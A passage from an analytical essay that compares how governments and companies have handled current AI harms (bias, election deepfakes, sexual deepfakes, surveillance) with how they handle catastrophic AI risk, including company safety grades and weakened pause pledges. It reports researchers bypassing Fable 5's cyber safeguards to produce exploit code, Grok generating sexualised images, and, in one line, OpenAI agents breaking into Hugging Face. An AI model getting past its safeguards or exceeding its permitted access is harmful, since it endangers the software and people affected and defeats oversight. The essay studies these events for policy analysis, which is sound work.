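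| Workday lawsuit | Undecided | Depends on the court | Older laws applied | Slow |
| Dutch benefits | Five years late | Yes, after exposure | Yes | Slow and inaccurate |

The claim that institutions have failed on bias is therefore too broad. Where outsiders measured a fault in a particular product and published the result, the fault often shrank quickly, as also happened with the hospital program that ranked Black patients too low. But catastrophic risks may be harder to reduce this way. Anybody could pay to run 1,270 photographs through a face-analysis program, while outsiders cannot freely test a model that its developer has not released. Each company could also repair its program without waiting for rivals or a legislature. The repair made the program more attractive to customers, an appeal that a safety measure lacks if it delays a profitable model.

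The enforcement failures are more worrying for catastrophic risk. New York relied on employers to decide whether the law applied to them, and its inspectors overlooked most of the possible violations. A safety law for frontier models would fail in the same way if it relied on developers to report their own dangerous models and on inspectors who could not recognise one. Missed violations would also matter more. Suppose again that each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of breaking a vital safety rule. If inspectors catch 90% of violations, the chance that at least one violation goes undetected is about 5%. If they catch 6%, as New York's agency may have done, the chance is 39%.

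The New York case on its own is weak evidence about how inspectors would act if they feared a catastrophe, because they would presumably try harder than a city agency checking whether employers had posted their audits. The Dutch case is harder to dismiss, because by 2021 the government had the motive and the money but still struggled to identify its victims.

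## The record on misinformation and surveillance

A weak response to a small problem is poor evidence of incompetence, so we need to know how much damage AI-made misinformation has done before we can judge how institutions have handled it. Surveillance raises a different difficulty, because governments often buy and use the tools critics want them to restrict.

### How much AI-made content has affected elections

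Nearly half of the world's population could vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024, and many commentators expected AI-made falsehoods to disrupt them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody was trying to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI, such as by hiring a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

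They had predicted this result, and a database of known cases omits undetected fakes. The cost of making a single item is also a poor guide to the cost of making ten thousand. But other counts were low too. According to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024), the Alan Turing Institute found only 27 viral pieces of AI-made content in that summer's British, French and EU elections. The News Literacy Project collected nearly 1,000 examples of misinformation about the American presidential election, only 6% of which involved generative AI.

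Harmless AI content is much more common than harmful AI content. *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used AI detectors on posts from July to September 2024 about the American election, and classified 12.3% of the images and 1.4% of the texts as AI-made. About a tenth of the users who shared AI images accounted for 80% of those images.

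Detection errors matter a great deal when most images are genuine. A later study reported that this method has a false-positive rate of 6.5% and a false-negative rate of 1.6%. If those rates applied to all the images, half of the flagged images would be genuine, and the true share of AI images would be about 6%.

The later study, *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026), examined what candidates themselves publish. The researchers collected websites, emails and X posts from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates for American office between 2023 and 2025. Their detectors flagged 7.6% of the texts and 6.1% of the images as AI-made. The figure for images is very uncertain. In a test on 340 images, half of them labelled AI-made, the image detector wrongly flagged about one in ten of the others. At that rate it would have flagged more than 6.1% of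 the candidates' images even if none were AI-made. The finding on disclosure is firmer. Only one campaign website mentioned AI-made content, and none of 505 flagged images on X carried a label.

*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) classified 5.86% of election images on X, Bluesky and Reddit as deepfakes. Most were benign, and the harmful ones drew little attention. In the Dutch election that October, there was little AI content, but some deepfake posts received 23 times as much engagement as ordinary political posts, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). High engagement doesn't show that a deepfake persuaded people, since some share fakes to mock them. On the eve of Ireland's presidential vote, a fake video showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, but she still won, according to The Week's *Believe it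 when AI see it*.

Political advertisements using AI became much more common in the American midterms of November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 advertisements made or enhanced with AI by early September, and 69% of them did not disclose it. By October the project had found 220, worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Part of the increase may be due to a closer search, and the project considers its totals an undercount.

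After the vote, Javaid (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that the advertisements had not swayed voters (*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. His victory alone is weak evidence that the fakes had no effect, because he might have won by more without them.

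Older research on campaigns is better evidence. *Don't Panic Yet*, a 2025 review, cites a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments which found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. Most voters already have a party, and a new falsehood is one of many things competing for their attention. The people who consume the most misinformation usually seek it out and tend to agree with it already.

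These studies cannot rule out small effects. In an electorate of five million, a fake that made one voter in a thousand switch sides would change the margin by 10,000 votes, too few for most studies to detect but enough to decide a very close race. Conversations with chatbots can also change opinions more than advertisements do, although few voters talk to chatbots about elections. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which 8% of American adults had asked a chatbot for information about the 2026 vote.

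Fakes could also do harm by making people doubt genuine evidence. Donald Trump falsely claimed that a video montage of his gaffes and a real crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters were AI-made, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Researchers have measured this damage much less than effects on votes. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *L'écosystème canadien de l'information durant l'élection fédérale de 2025* concluded that manipulation and weak platform governance did not change the election result but were steadily eroding democratic trust. Trust in the voting process itself stayed relatively strong.

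In the most serious case, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024 after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, the surprise winner. The campaign had little to do with AI-made content, and nobody has established how many votes it changed. The case shows that online manipulation can lead a court to annul an election without proof that it changed the outcome.

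The best current estimate is that AI-made falsehoods have changed few votes, so a weak response to election deepfakes is about as likely from institutions that would prevent catastrophic AI risks as from those that would fail to (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

### What governments and companies did about it

American legislators disagree about what counts as misinformation, and the Constitution limits what they could do even if they agreed. *The Right to Lie with AI?* (Stewart and Littau, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Alvarez*, about a man who falsely claimed to have a military medal, strongly protects false political speech. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes about two weeks after the governor signed it.

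At least 29 states now restrict AI in campaign advertisements (FiftyPlusOne, *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 2026), although many of the rules apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before a vote. There is no federal law. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared candidates' use of AI content before and after their state's law took effect, and with that of candidates in other states in the same year. They found no overall difference. Candidates for federal office used modestly less AI content under such a law, but the researchers caution that the law may not be the reason. Most of the laws cover only deceptive content, while the study counted all AI content, so a candidate could obey the law without changing the result.

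The European Union has a stronger law. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, and lets the European Commission fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. The Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and imposed the first fine under the act, €120 million, in December 2025. The fine was for misleading users with paid "verified" badges, keeping a poor public record of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. Officials could check these faults without deciding which posts were true. The Commission left the harder part of the case, on illegal content and information manipulation, for later.

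Two years is slow for a regulator when what it regulates can change an election in a few weeks. The Commission also faced opposition from the United States. Later in December 2025, the US government barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped create the act, and to four campaigners against online abuse and disinformation, accusing them of promoting censorship. US officials considered the European solution itself to be the harm, so the two sides disagreed about more than how to solve the problem.

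Platforms' voluntary measures were easier to undo. Meta began paying independent fact-checkers in 2016, after criticism of its role in that year's American election. In January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, it announced that it would end the programme in the United States and let users write corrective notes instead. DFRLab's *How social media shaped the 2025 Canadian election* (2025) describes the decision as removing a protection when AI-enabled deception made it more necessary.

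The end of Meta's fact-checking may have done only modest harm to elections. According to *Don't Panic Yet*, fact-checking reliably corrects false beliefs but hardly changes how people feel about candidates or how they vote. How the program ended matters more for catastrophic risk. Meta dropped a safety measure it had run for eight years when the politics changed, and no American law prevented it. A frontier developer could drop a voluntary promise to test dangerous models in the same way.

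AI companies can still detect some abuse of their own products. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write stories under their names. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that they placed almost 100 stories in small and medium-sized outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media drew little attention, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's report also described a Russian operation that ran a front research centre in Latin America, with apparently unwitting local staff, and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Some of the operation's claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them.

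OpenAI had records of what the operatives typed, which a government or newspaper would not have. But it noticed the operatives only after real outlets had published their work, and nobody outside the company can tell how many operations it missed. It could not have seen them if they had run a model on their own computers. The companies' safeguards do not stop ordinary users either. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, found that chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-made images, even ones they had made themselves.

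### Sexual deepfakes

Almost nobody defends making fake sexual images of people without their consent. These images became widespread at the end of 2017, and in 2019 the company Deeptrace reported that 96% of the deepfake videos it found online were pornography of this kind. So early on, people had measured the problem and broadly agreed that it was wrong, and each case had a clear victim.

Congress did not pass the Take It Down Act until 2025, although the Senate approved it without opposition and the House by 409 votes to 2. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had another year, until May 2026, to set up their removal systems. Some states had acted much earlier, beginning with Virginia in 2019. The delay in Congress shows that even a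 widely supported bill does not become law until somebody with influence makes it a priority.

Before that deadline, in late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

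This time governments acted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January 2026, and Britain's regulator opened an investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, X announced it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The European Commission opened a case on 26 January. Officials could see the images and knew which company had made them, and that company could change the product everywhere at once.

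Early detection and prevention went much worse. xAI could have found the problem by trying a few obvious requests before releasing the feature. A law that gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image does not help a victim whose classmates have already seen it, and people can still use freely downloadable image models that no company can withdraw.

An earlier case of election deception followed a similar course. The offender was known and his act was unpopular, but the government was quicker to announce a penalty than to make it effective. In January 2024 a political consultant sent New Hampshire voters a recorded call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission confirmed within 18 days that existing law barred AI voices in such calls, and it fined the consultant $6 million that September. A jury acquitted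 him of criminal charges in 2025, and he told reporters that he would not pay the fine.

### When the state is the customer

A government that fails to remove a deepfake usually gains nothing from the failure. But police and intelligence agencies use surveillance to do their jobs, so the officials who would have to limit it may not want to. A weak rule on surveillance that critics see as a failure may be what those officials intended, so it is mainly evidence about their motives.

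Companies also watch people for commercial reasons. In *AI and the Evolution of Social Media*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders cite a Consumer Reports finding that more than 2,200 companies tracked the average Facebook user's web activity for Facebook. They blame advertising, which rewards platforms for knowing as much as possible about each person, and Congress, which takes the industry's donations and does not regulate it. They wrote in 2024 that AI companies would face the same incentives, but they treated this history as a warning and thought there was still time to do better.

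Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from websites and social media without asking anyone, and sells customers, including the police, a service that searches them for a face. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. These penalties total almost €96 million.

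European regulators found it much easier to fine Clearview than to collect the money. The company is American, has no office in the EU and denies that European law applies to it. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, accusing Clearview of ignoring the fines and bans. The Dutch authority had already said it was investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. The regulators had noticed the problem, wanted to act and largely agreed with each other, but they had no assets to seize, and the US government, which had jurisdiction over Clearview, was one of its customers.

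Regulators had more success against Clearview users in their own countries. In 2021 the Swedish data protection authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for using Clearview unlawfully. In the United States, plaintiffs sued Clearview under an Illinois law that lets people sue over the use of their biometric data, and a 2022 settlement barred the company from selling access to its database to most private businesses nationwide. Most police forces could still use the database.

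Police face recognition has produced similar compromises. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at home, in front of his family, after the software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. Four and a half years later the city paid him $300,000, agreed to review earlier cases, and agreed that officers could no longer arrest someone based on a match alone. That rule addressed the human error behind several wrongful arrests, regardless of how accurate the software was, and let police keep using it.

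Some cities banned police use of face recognition and then loosened the bans. New Orleans banned it in 2020 but in 2022 allowed it for investigating violent crimes. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that officers had also been receiving live alerts from a private network of cameras, although the city's rules permitted searches only for particular suspects. The council was able to agree on a limit but did not know that the police were bypassing it.

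The EU's AI Act has the best-known limits. Since February 2025 it has banned the untargeted copying of facial images to build databases like Clearview's. It also bans police from identifying people in public places with live face recognition, with three exceptions:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
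- finding suspects in serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A court or independent authority normally has to approve each use of live identification in advance. The European Parliament had voted for a complete ban in 2023, and national governments negotiated the exceptions. Police may also search recorded video under looser rules, so they can avoid most of the restrictions on live identification by waiting until a protest is over. In March 2025 Hungary showed how a government could use such gaps when it authorised face recognition to identify people who attended banned events, including Budapest's Pride march. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

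American intelligence agencies have kept an even broader power. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them compel American companies to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad, without a warrant for each target. The law predates modern AI, but it is a good test of whether a legislature will restrain a surveillance tool that officials value. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to targets, and the FBI can search the collected data for information about those Americans. A court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including searches for information about protesters and political donors.

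Congress had a chance to respond when it renewed Section 702 in April 2024. An amendment would have required a warrant for most searches about Americans. The Biden administration opposed it, and it failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. To win over sceptics, the bill's supporters shortened the renewal from five years to two.

The executive branch did correct some of the abuse. The FBI changed its search system so that agents had to choose to include Section 702 data, and it required more approvals. Its searches about Americans fell from almost 3 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023. Officials had a reason to make these changes because the scandal threatened Section 702's renewal. The changes also let them reduce careless searches while keeping the searches they wanted, which the warrant requirement might have blocked.

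### Which conditions produced action

| Case | Agreement on the goal | Offender within reach | Officials value the tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden robocall | Wide | Yes | No | Ruling in 18 days, fine in eight months |
| Falsehoods on X | Narrow | Yes | Some politicians do | First EU fine after two years |
| Grok's sexual images | Wide | Yes | No | Product changed within weeks |
| Clearview AI in Europe | Wide among regulators | No | Some police do | Large fines, which the company ignored |
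| Police face recognition | Partial | Yes | Yes | Limits on use, some later relaxed |
| Section 702 | Divided | Yes | Yes | Fewer searches, power renewed |

Action came fastest when people agreed on the goal and knew whom to pursue. The Take It Down Act is an important exception, since Congress took more than five years to act on a harm that almost everyone condemned. The comparison covers only six prominent cases, and the fast ones were also simpler. Turning off one chatbot feature is easier than deciding how a platform should treat political speech.

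When officials valued a tool, they usually accepted rules about how to use it but rejected rules that would take it away. They were most willing to accept restrictions after a lawsuit or a scandal, or when a power was about to expire. Governments do sometimes restrain themselves, but they tend to stop short of giving up something they want.

The implications for AI-assisted weapons depend on who would use them. If a terrorist group designed a pathogen with a model's help, nearly every government would want to stop it, as in the Grok case. The speed of the response in January 2026 is mildly encouraging evidence that governments would be willing to act. But that response came after Grok had produced about three million images, and a government that takes two weeks to respond to a pathogen may be too late. It would also need a company that could switch the model off. If the terrorists had downloaded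 the model, or its developer were beyond the government's reach, the Clearview case would be a better guide.

States that want AI for cyberattacks or autonomous weapons are more like the police and intelligence agencies. The surveillance record suggests that they will accept approval procedures and audits more readily than a ban, and will exempt national security from laws that bind everyone else, as the EU has done. This evidence has a likelihood ratio well above 1 for that part of the problem, because a government that was going to limit its own dangerous capabilities would probably have been more willing to limit its use of surveillance cameras.

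Losing control of AI falls between these cases. No government wants it to happen, just as no police chief wants to arrest the wrong person. But police chiefs have tolerated some mistakes to get the arrests that face recognition makes possible. Governments may likewise tolerate some risk of losing control to get more capable models, especially if they expect a rival to build them. The comparison probably overstates governments' tolerance, because losing control would also endanger the officials themselves.

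## How the same institutions have treated catastrophic risk

Governments and companies have been making decisions about catastrophic AI risk while struggling with current harms. Comparing how the same institution handled both is more direct than reasoning from current harms alone. If it did equally badly on discrimination and on dangerous models, the natural explanation would be a general weakness. If it neglected one and acted on the other, the reason is more likely to be what its leaders wanted or how hard each task was.

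### The European Union's two timetables

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for current harms and catastrophic risks. Its rules on "high-risk" systems cover software that helps make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, and include the act's main protections against discrimination. Other rules cover general-purpose models, and developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The rules on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to follow a year later.

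In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Already in force |
| High-risk systems in hiring, credit, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
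| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The official reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was that legislators wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the high-risk rules applied. Standards for hiring software, credit scoring and exam marking have to suit thousands of companies in different industries, while only a few companies develop the most capable models. So although these dates alone suggest that the EU put systemic risk ahead of discrimination, the delay is evidence of limited capacity as well as weak motivation. It also affects more than discrimination, since the National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among the postponed uses.

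The same amendment strengthened some protections against current harms. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it gives companies a broader legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. The Slovenian regulator AKOS describes the new bans on sexual images, which legislators scheduled to begin less than a year after Grok produced millions of such images. The EU acted quickly on one current harm while delaying action on another in the same law. Almost everyone agreed about the images, and officials did not need a technical standard to recognise them.

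An early start date is also weak evidence of what developers do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, ranked France's Mistral last. By June 2026, ten months after the rules on general-purpose models began to apply, Mistral had not published a framework for managing the risks of its most capable models. This does not prove that Mistral broke the law, because it may have given officials unpublished information. But outsiders could not tell whether the rules had made Europe's leading developer more careful.

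### Laws in American states

The Future of Life Institute lists three state laws that affect frontier developers and were in force or due to take effect by mid-2026: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its law against algorithmic discrimination before it had applied. These cases could suggest that states find catastrophic risk easier to regulate than current harms, but they are weak evidence about how any one legislature treats the two problems, because they involve different legislatures.

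Illinois is a better comparison, because its legislature has acted on both current harms and catastrophic risks. Its older law on biometric data let plaintiffs win limits on Clearview AI's face-recognition business, and the state has now added a law on frontier AI. A single state can't establish a pattern, but Illinois shows that acting on one problem doesn't have to prevent action on the other. State laws of both kinds may face federal opposition. The law firm Lathrop GPM connects the federal government's 2026 AI policy to a December 2025 order in which President Trump sought to override state AI laws.

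### A government that opposed AI rules

The clearest contrast is the Trump administration, which objected to many efforts to reduce bias and misinformation rather than trying and failing to reduce them. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI. He later issued an order against "woke AI", and his government barred several European campaigners against online disinformation from entering the United States. The lack of federal progress is therefore mainly evidence about what officials wanted.

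Government testing of AI models for dangerous capabilities continued after the change of president. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that warns against giving officials control over AI releases, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine their models before release since 2024. Other leading companies joined the arrangement in 2026.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit flaws in software. It identified thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in virtually every major operating system and browser. Less than two months later, on 2 June, Trump signed an order on advanced AI. Its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), first praises the administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints"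 on AI developers, then sets out a system for reviewing their most capable models:

- The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability.
- Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.
- The government and the developer choose together which partners get early access, so that they can strengthen their defences.

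The order gave agencies 60 days to set this up. It also told them to start a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. These measures are close to the resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. But the order provided no new money, and asked officials to check whether existing grant programmes had any available.

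The order covers only part of catastrophic risk. It does not mention biological weapons or AI that escapes human control, and a model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify for review. The order also rules out mandatory licensing. According to Just Security, a legal and policy journal, the president could not have required licences without a new law or existing legal authority. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order nevertheless created a government test of when a model becomes dangerous, which a mandatory system would need.

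### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including those among its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

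According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials were alarmed because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same exploitation task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight succeeded. If every model can produce such a demonstration, it is equally likely to come from an unusually dangerous model or an ordinary one (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it does not help tell them apart.

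This account comes from the company whose product was suspended, and the government may have had other evidence. The government's letter gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If the account is right, officials were willing to act within three days of a release but could not yet judge which models to act against. The Dutch government had similar trouble identifying the victims of its benefits scandal.

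The government also lacked a suitable law. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export-control law a strained basis for restricting a model. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for the files that make up a model, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision to restrict the model arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through clear, public procedures.

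The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocked more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power. The intervention produced these concessions even though the original evidence was apparently weak.

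OpenAI was more cautious after this. On 26 June it limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and about twelve days later officials approved a wider release. Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. In his view, companies now need permission in practice, although the order says they do not.

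Since February the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic over the military's use of its models, and critics suspected that the controls were partly a punishment. If so, the controls are poor evidence that the government wants to prevent catastrophes. The request to OpenAI makes it less likely that punishment was the only motive, because OpenAI had no such dispute and already had its own contract with the department. Officials probably were worried about cyberattacks, but they may have treated Anthropic more harshly than they would have treated another company.

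### A framework that outsiders cannot check

The administration finished its review framework in early August, roughly on schedule, and then kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether developers could still share models with other governments. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

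It is reasonable to keep the hacking test secret, since publishing it could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. Secrecy about the rules that set each party's duties is harder to justify. New York City enforced its hiring law poorly, but the state comptroller could re-examine the same companies and expose the poor enforcement. If the federal government reviews models just as badly, outsiders may not find out until a model causes serious harm.

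The two systems share another weakness. New York lets employers decide whether the law applies to their software, and the June order lets developers decide whether to submit their models for review. Developers of frontier models have a stronger reason to cooperate, because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. But the threat of similar treatment works only on companies that keep control of their models. クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), a Japanese report from August, says the review does not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

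If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the models available to the public trail the best ones by only a few months, this exemption limits what the review can achieve. Suppose a closed model with a dangerous ability goes through review in January, and an open-weight model with the same ability appears in June. The review gives defenders five months, which could be very valuable if they repair their software in time, but it does not keep the ability from attackers permanently.

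The testers' independence is also in doubt. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre to report to it informally. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent division. Closer contact might help the White House respond faster to a dangerous model, but it might also let officials approve a favoured company's model, or hold back a critic's, whatever the tests found.

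### Company grades on both problems

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, grades AI companies separately on current harms and on existential safety, which is their preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It also grades their safety frameworks, which are published plans for managing dangerous capabilities. Grades run from A+ to F. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June.

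| Company | Current harms | Existential safety | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | C |
| Z.ai | C- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F | D- |
| Meta | D- | F | C- |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F |
| xAI | F | F | D |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The rankings on current harms and existential safety largely agree. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the top three places on both. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance of the same three companies leading both would be 1 in 84. The rank correlation is about 0.84, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

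That figure depends almost entirely on the gap between the top three companies and the other six. Those six all got an F for existential safety, so we can't tell from those grades whether the less harmful among them are also better prepared for catastrophic risk. Their grades for safety frameworks do vary. Across all nine companies, framework grades have a correlation of about 0.74 with grades for current harms, but among the bottom six the correlation is only 0.06, so knowing how one of them had handled current harms would have been almost no help in predicting its framework grade. Meta, for example, did worse than Z.ai on current harms but got a better grade for its framework.

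Even the agreement at the top may partly result from how the companies were graded. The same panel assessed both subjects, although not every expert graded every domain, and a good impression of a company can influence all of its grades. The experts also relied mostly on what companies disclosed. The top three all answered the institute's survey, while four of the other six did not. A company that publishes a lot about its work could therefore get better grades on both subjects without being safer.

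The grade for current harms also leaves out much of what earlier sections covered. Four of its nine indicators are sets of benchmark tests, and others cover privacy, watermarks, past incidents and military use. Fairness is only one of several qualities the benchmarks measure, and none of the indicators measures whether employers or police use a company's models to discriminate. One reviewer called the grade "not a fully representative assessment of current harm."

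The Future of Life Institute and several of its reviewers were already worried about catastrophic risk. The index gives companies credit for endorsing a statement against building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. One reviewer, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction that Brauner and Chan defended. In the institute's announcement of the results, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous". A panel that thought catastrophe unlikely would probably have given higher grades for existential safety. It might still have ranked the companies in much the same order, because the top three publish far more safety research than the others.

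Seven of the nine companies got a better grade for current harms than for existential safety, and the other two failed both. This fits Soares's assumption that catastrophic risk is the harder problem. But the two grades measure different things. Reviewers could look at how released models behave when grading current harms, while for existential safety they had to judge plans and research for systems that do not exist yet. A company would struggle to earn a B for controlling such systems if no one knows how to control them.

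The previous edition found a similar pattern. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had received some of the worst possible grades for existential safety. Nearly the same panel graded both editions, so the earlier result adds little independent evidence.

### Which promises companies kept

Voluntary promises are a better test of companies' motives, because no regulator enforces them. Promises that rarely stop a company from selling a product have lasted better, though keeping them costs money. Five of the nine companies have published safety frameworks and updated them. Several let outsiders test their models before release and pay people who find faults.

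The most demanding promise was to stop development if a model came too close to a dangerous threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped it. Anthropic once committed to pausing on its own, but now says only that it would consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar protections. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the companies retreated while models were becoming more capable, which is the situation the promises were meant for.

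Companies have a serious argument for promising to pause only if their competitors do. If a careful company stops and a careless one continues, the careless one takes the lead and the world may be no safer. But this condition makes any pause much less likely. Suppose each of four companies has an independent 70% chance of being willing to stop. With unconditional promises, nearly three would stop on average. If each will stop only when all the others do, the chance that any of them stops is 24%. When Anthropic and OpenAI called for a pause in 2026, they added further conditions: companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. Nobody had defined what would start or end the pause.

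Between 2024 and 2026, the four American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, also dropped earlier bans on military uses of their models. This affects both current harms and catastrophic risk, since military AI can already contribute to civilian deaths and could later be part of a catastrophe. Like Meta's decision to end fact-checking in the United States, these changes show how easily a company can abandon a voluntary rule when keeping it would mean losing customers or political support.

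At least one company, however, has accepted a large loss to keep a limit on how customers use its models. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it gave up the contract. No company has yet shown that it would accept a similar loss by halting its own research while competitors carried on.

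Even the best companies have other gaps. The index found that none of the nine had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. Such a trial compares how much harm people could do with and without the model's help. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had used one model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan came to see this period of internal use before release as especially dangerous.

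### Whether the obstacle is will or capacity

Each of these governments acted on one problem while neglecting another or delaying action on it, which suggests that their actions often depend on their motives. The Trump administration had opposed AI regulation on principle, but it restricted a popular product three days after release once officials believed it was a security threat. This fits Shah's prediction that people would act on a danger once it was severe and clear.

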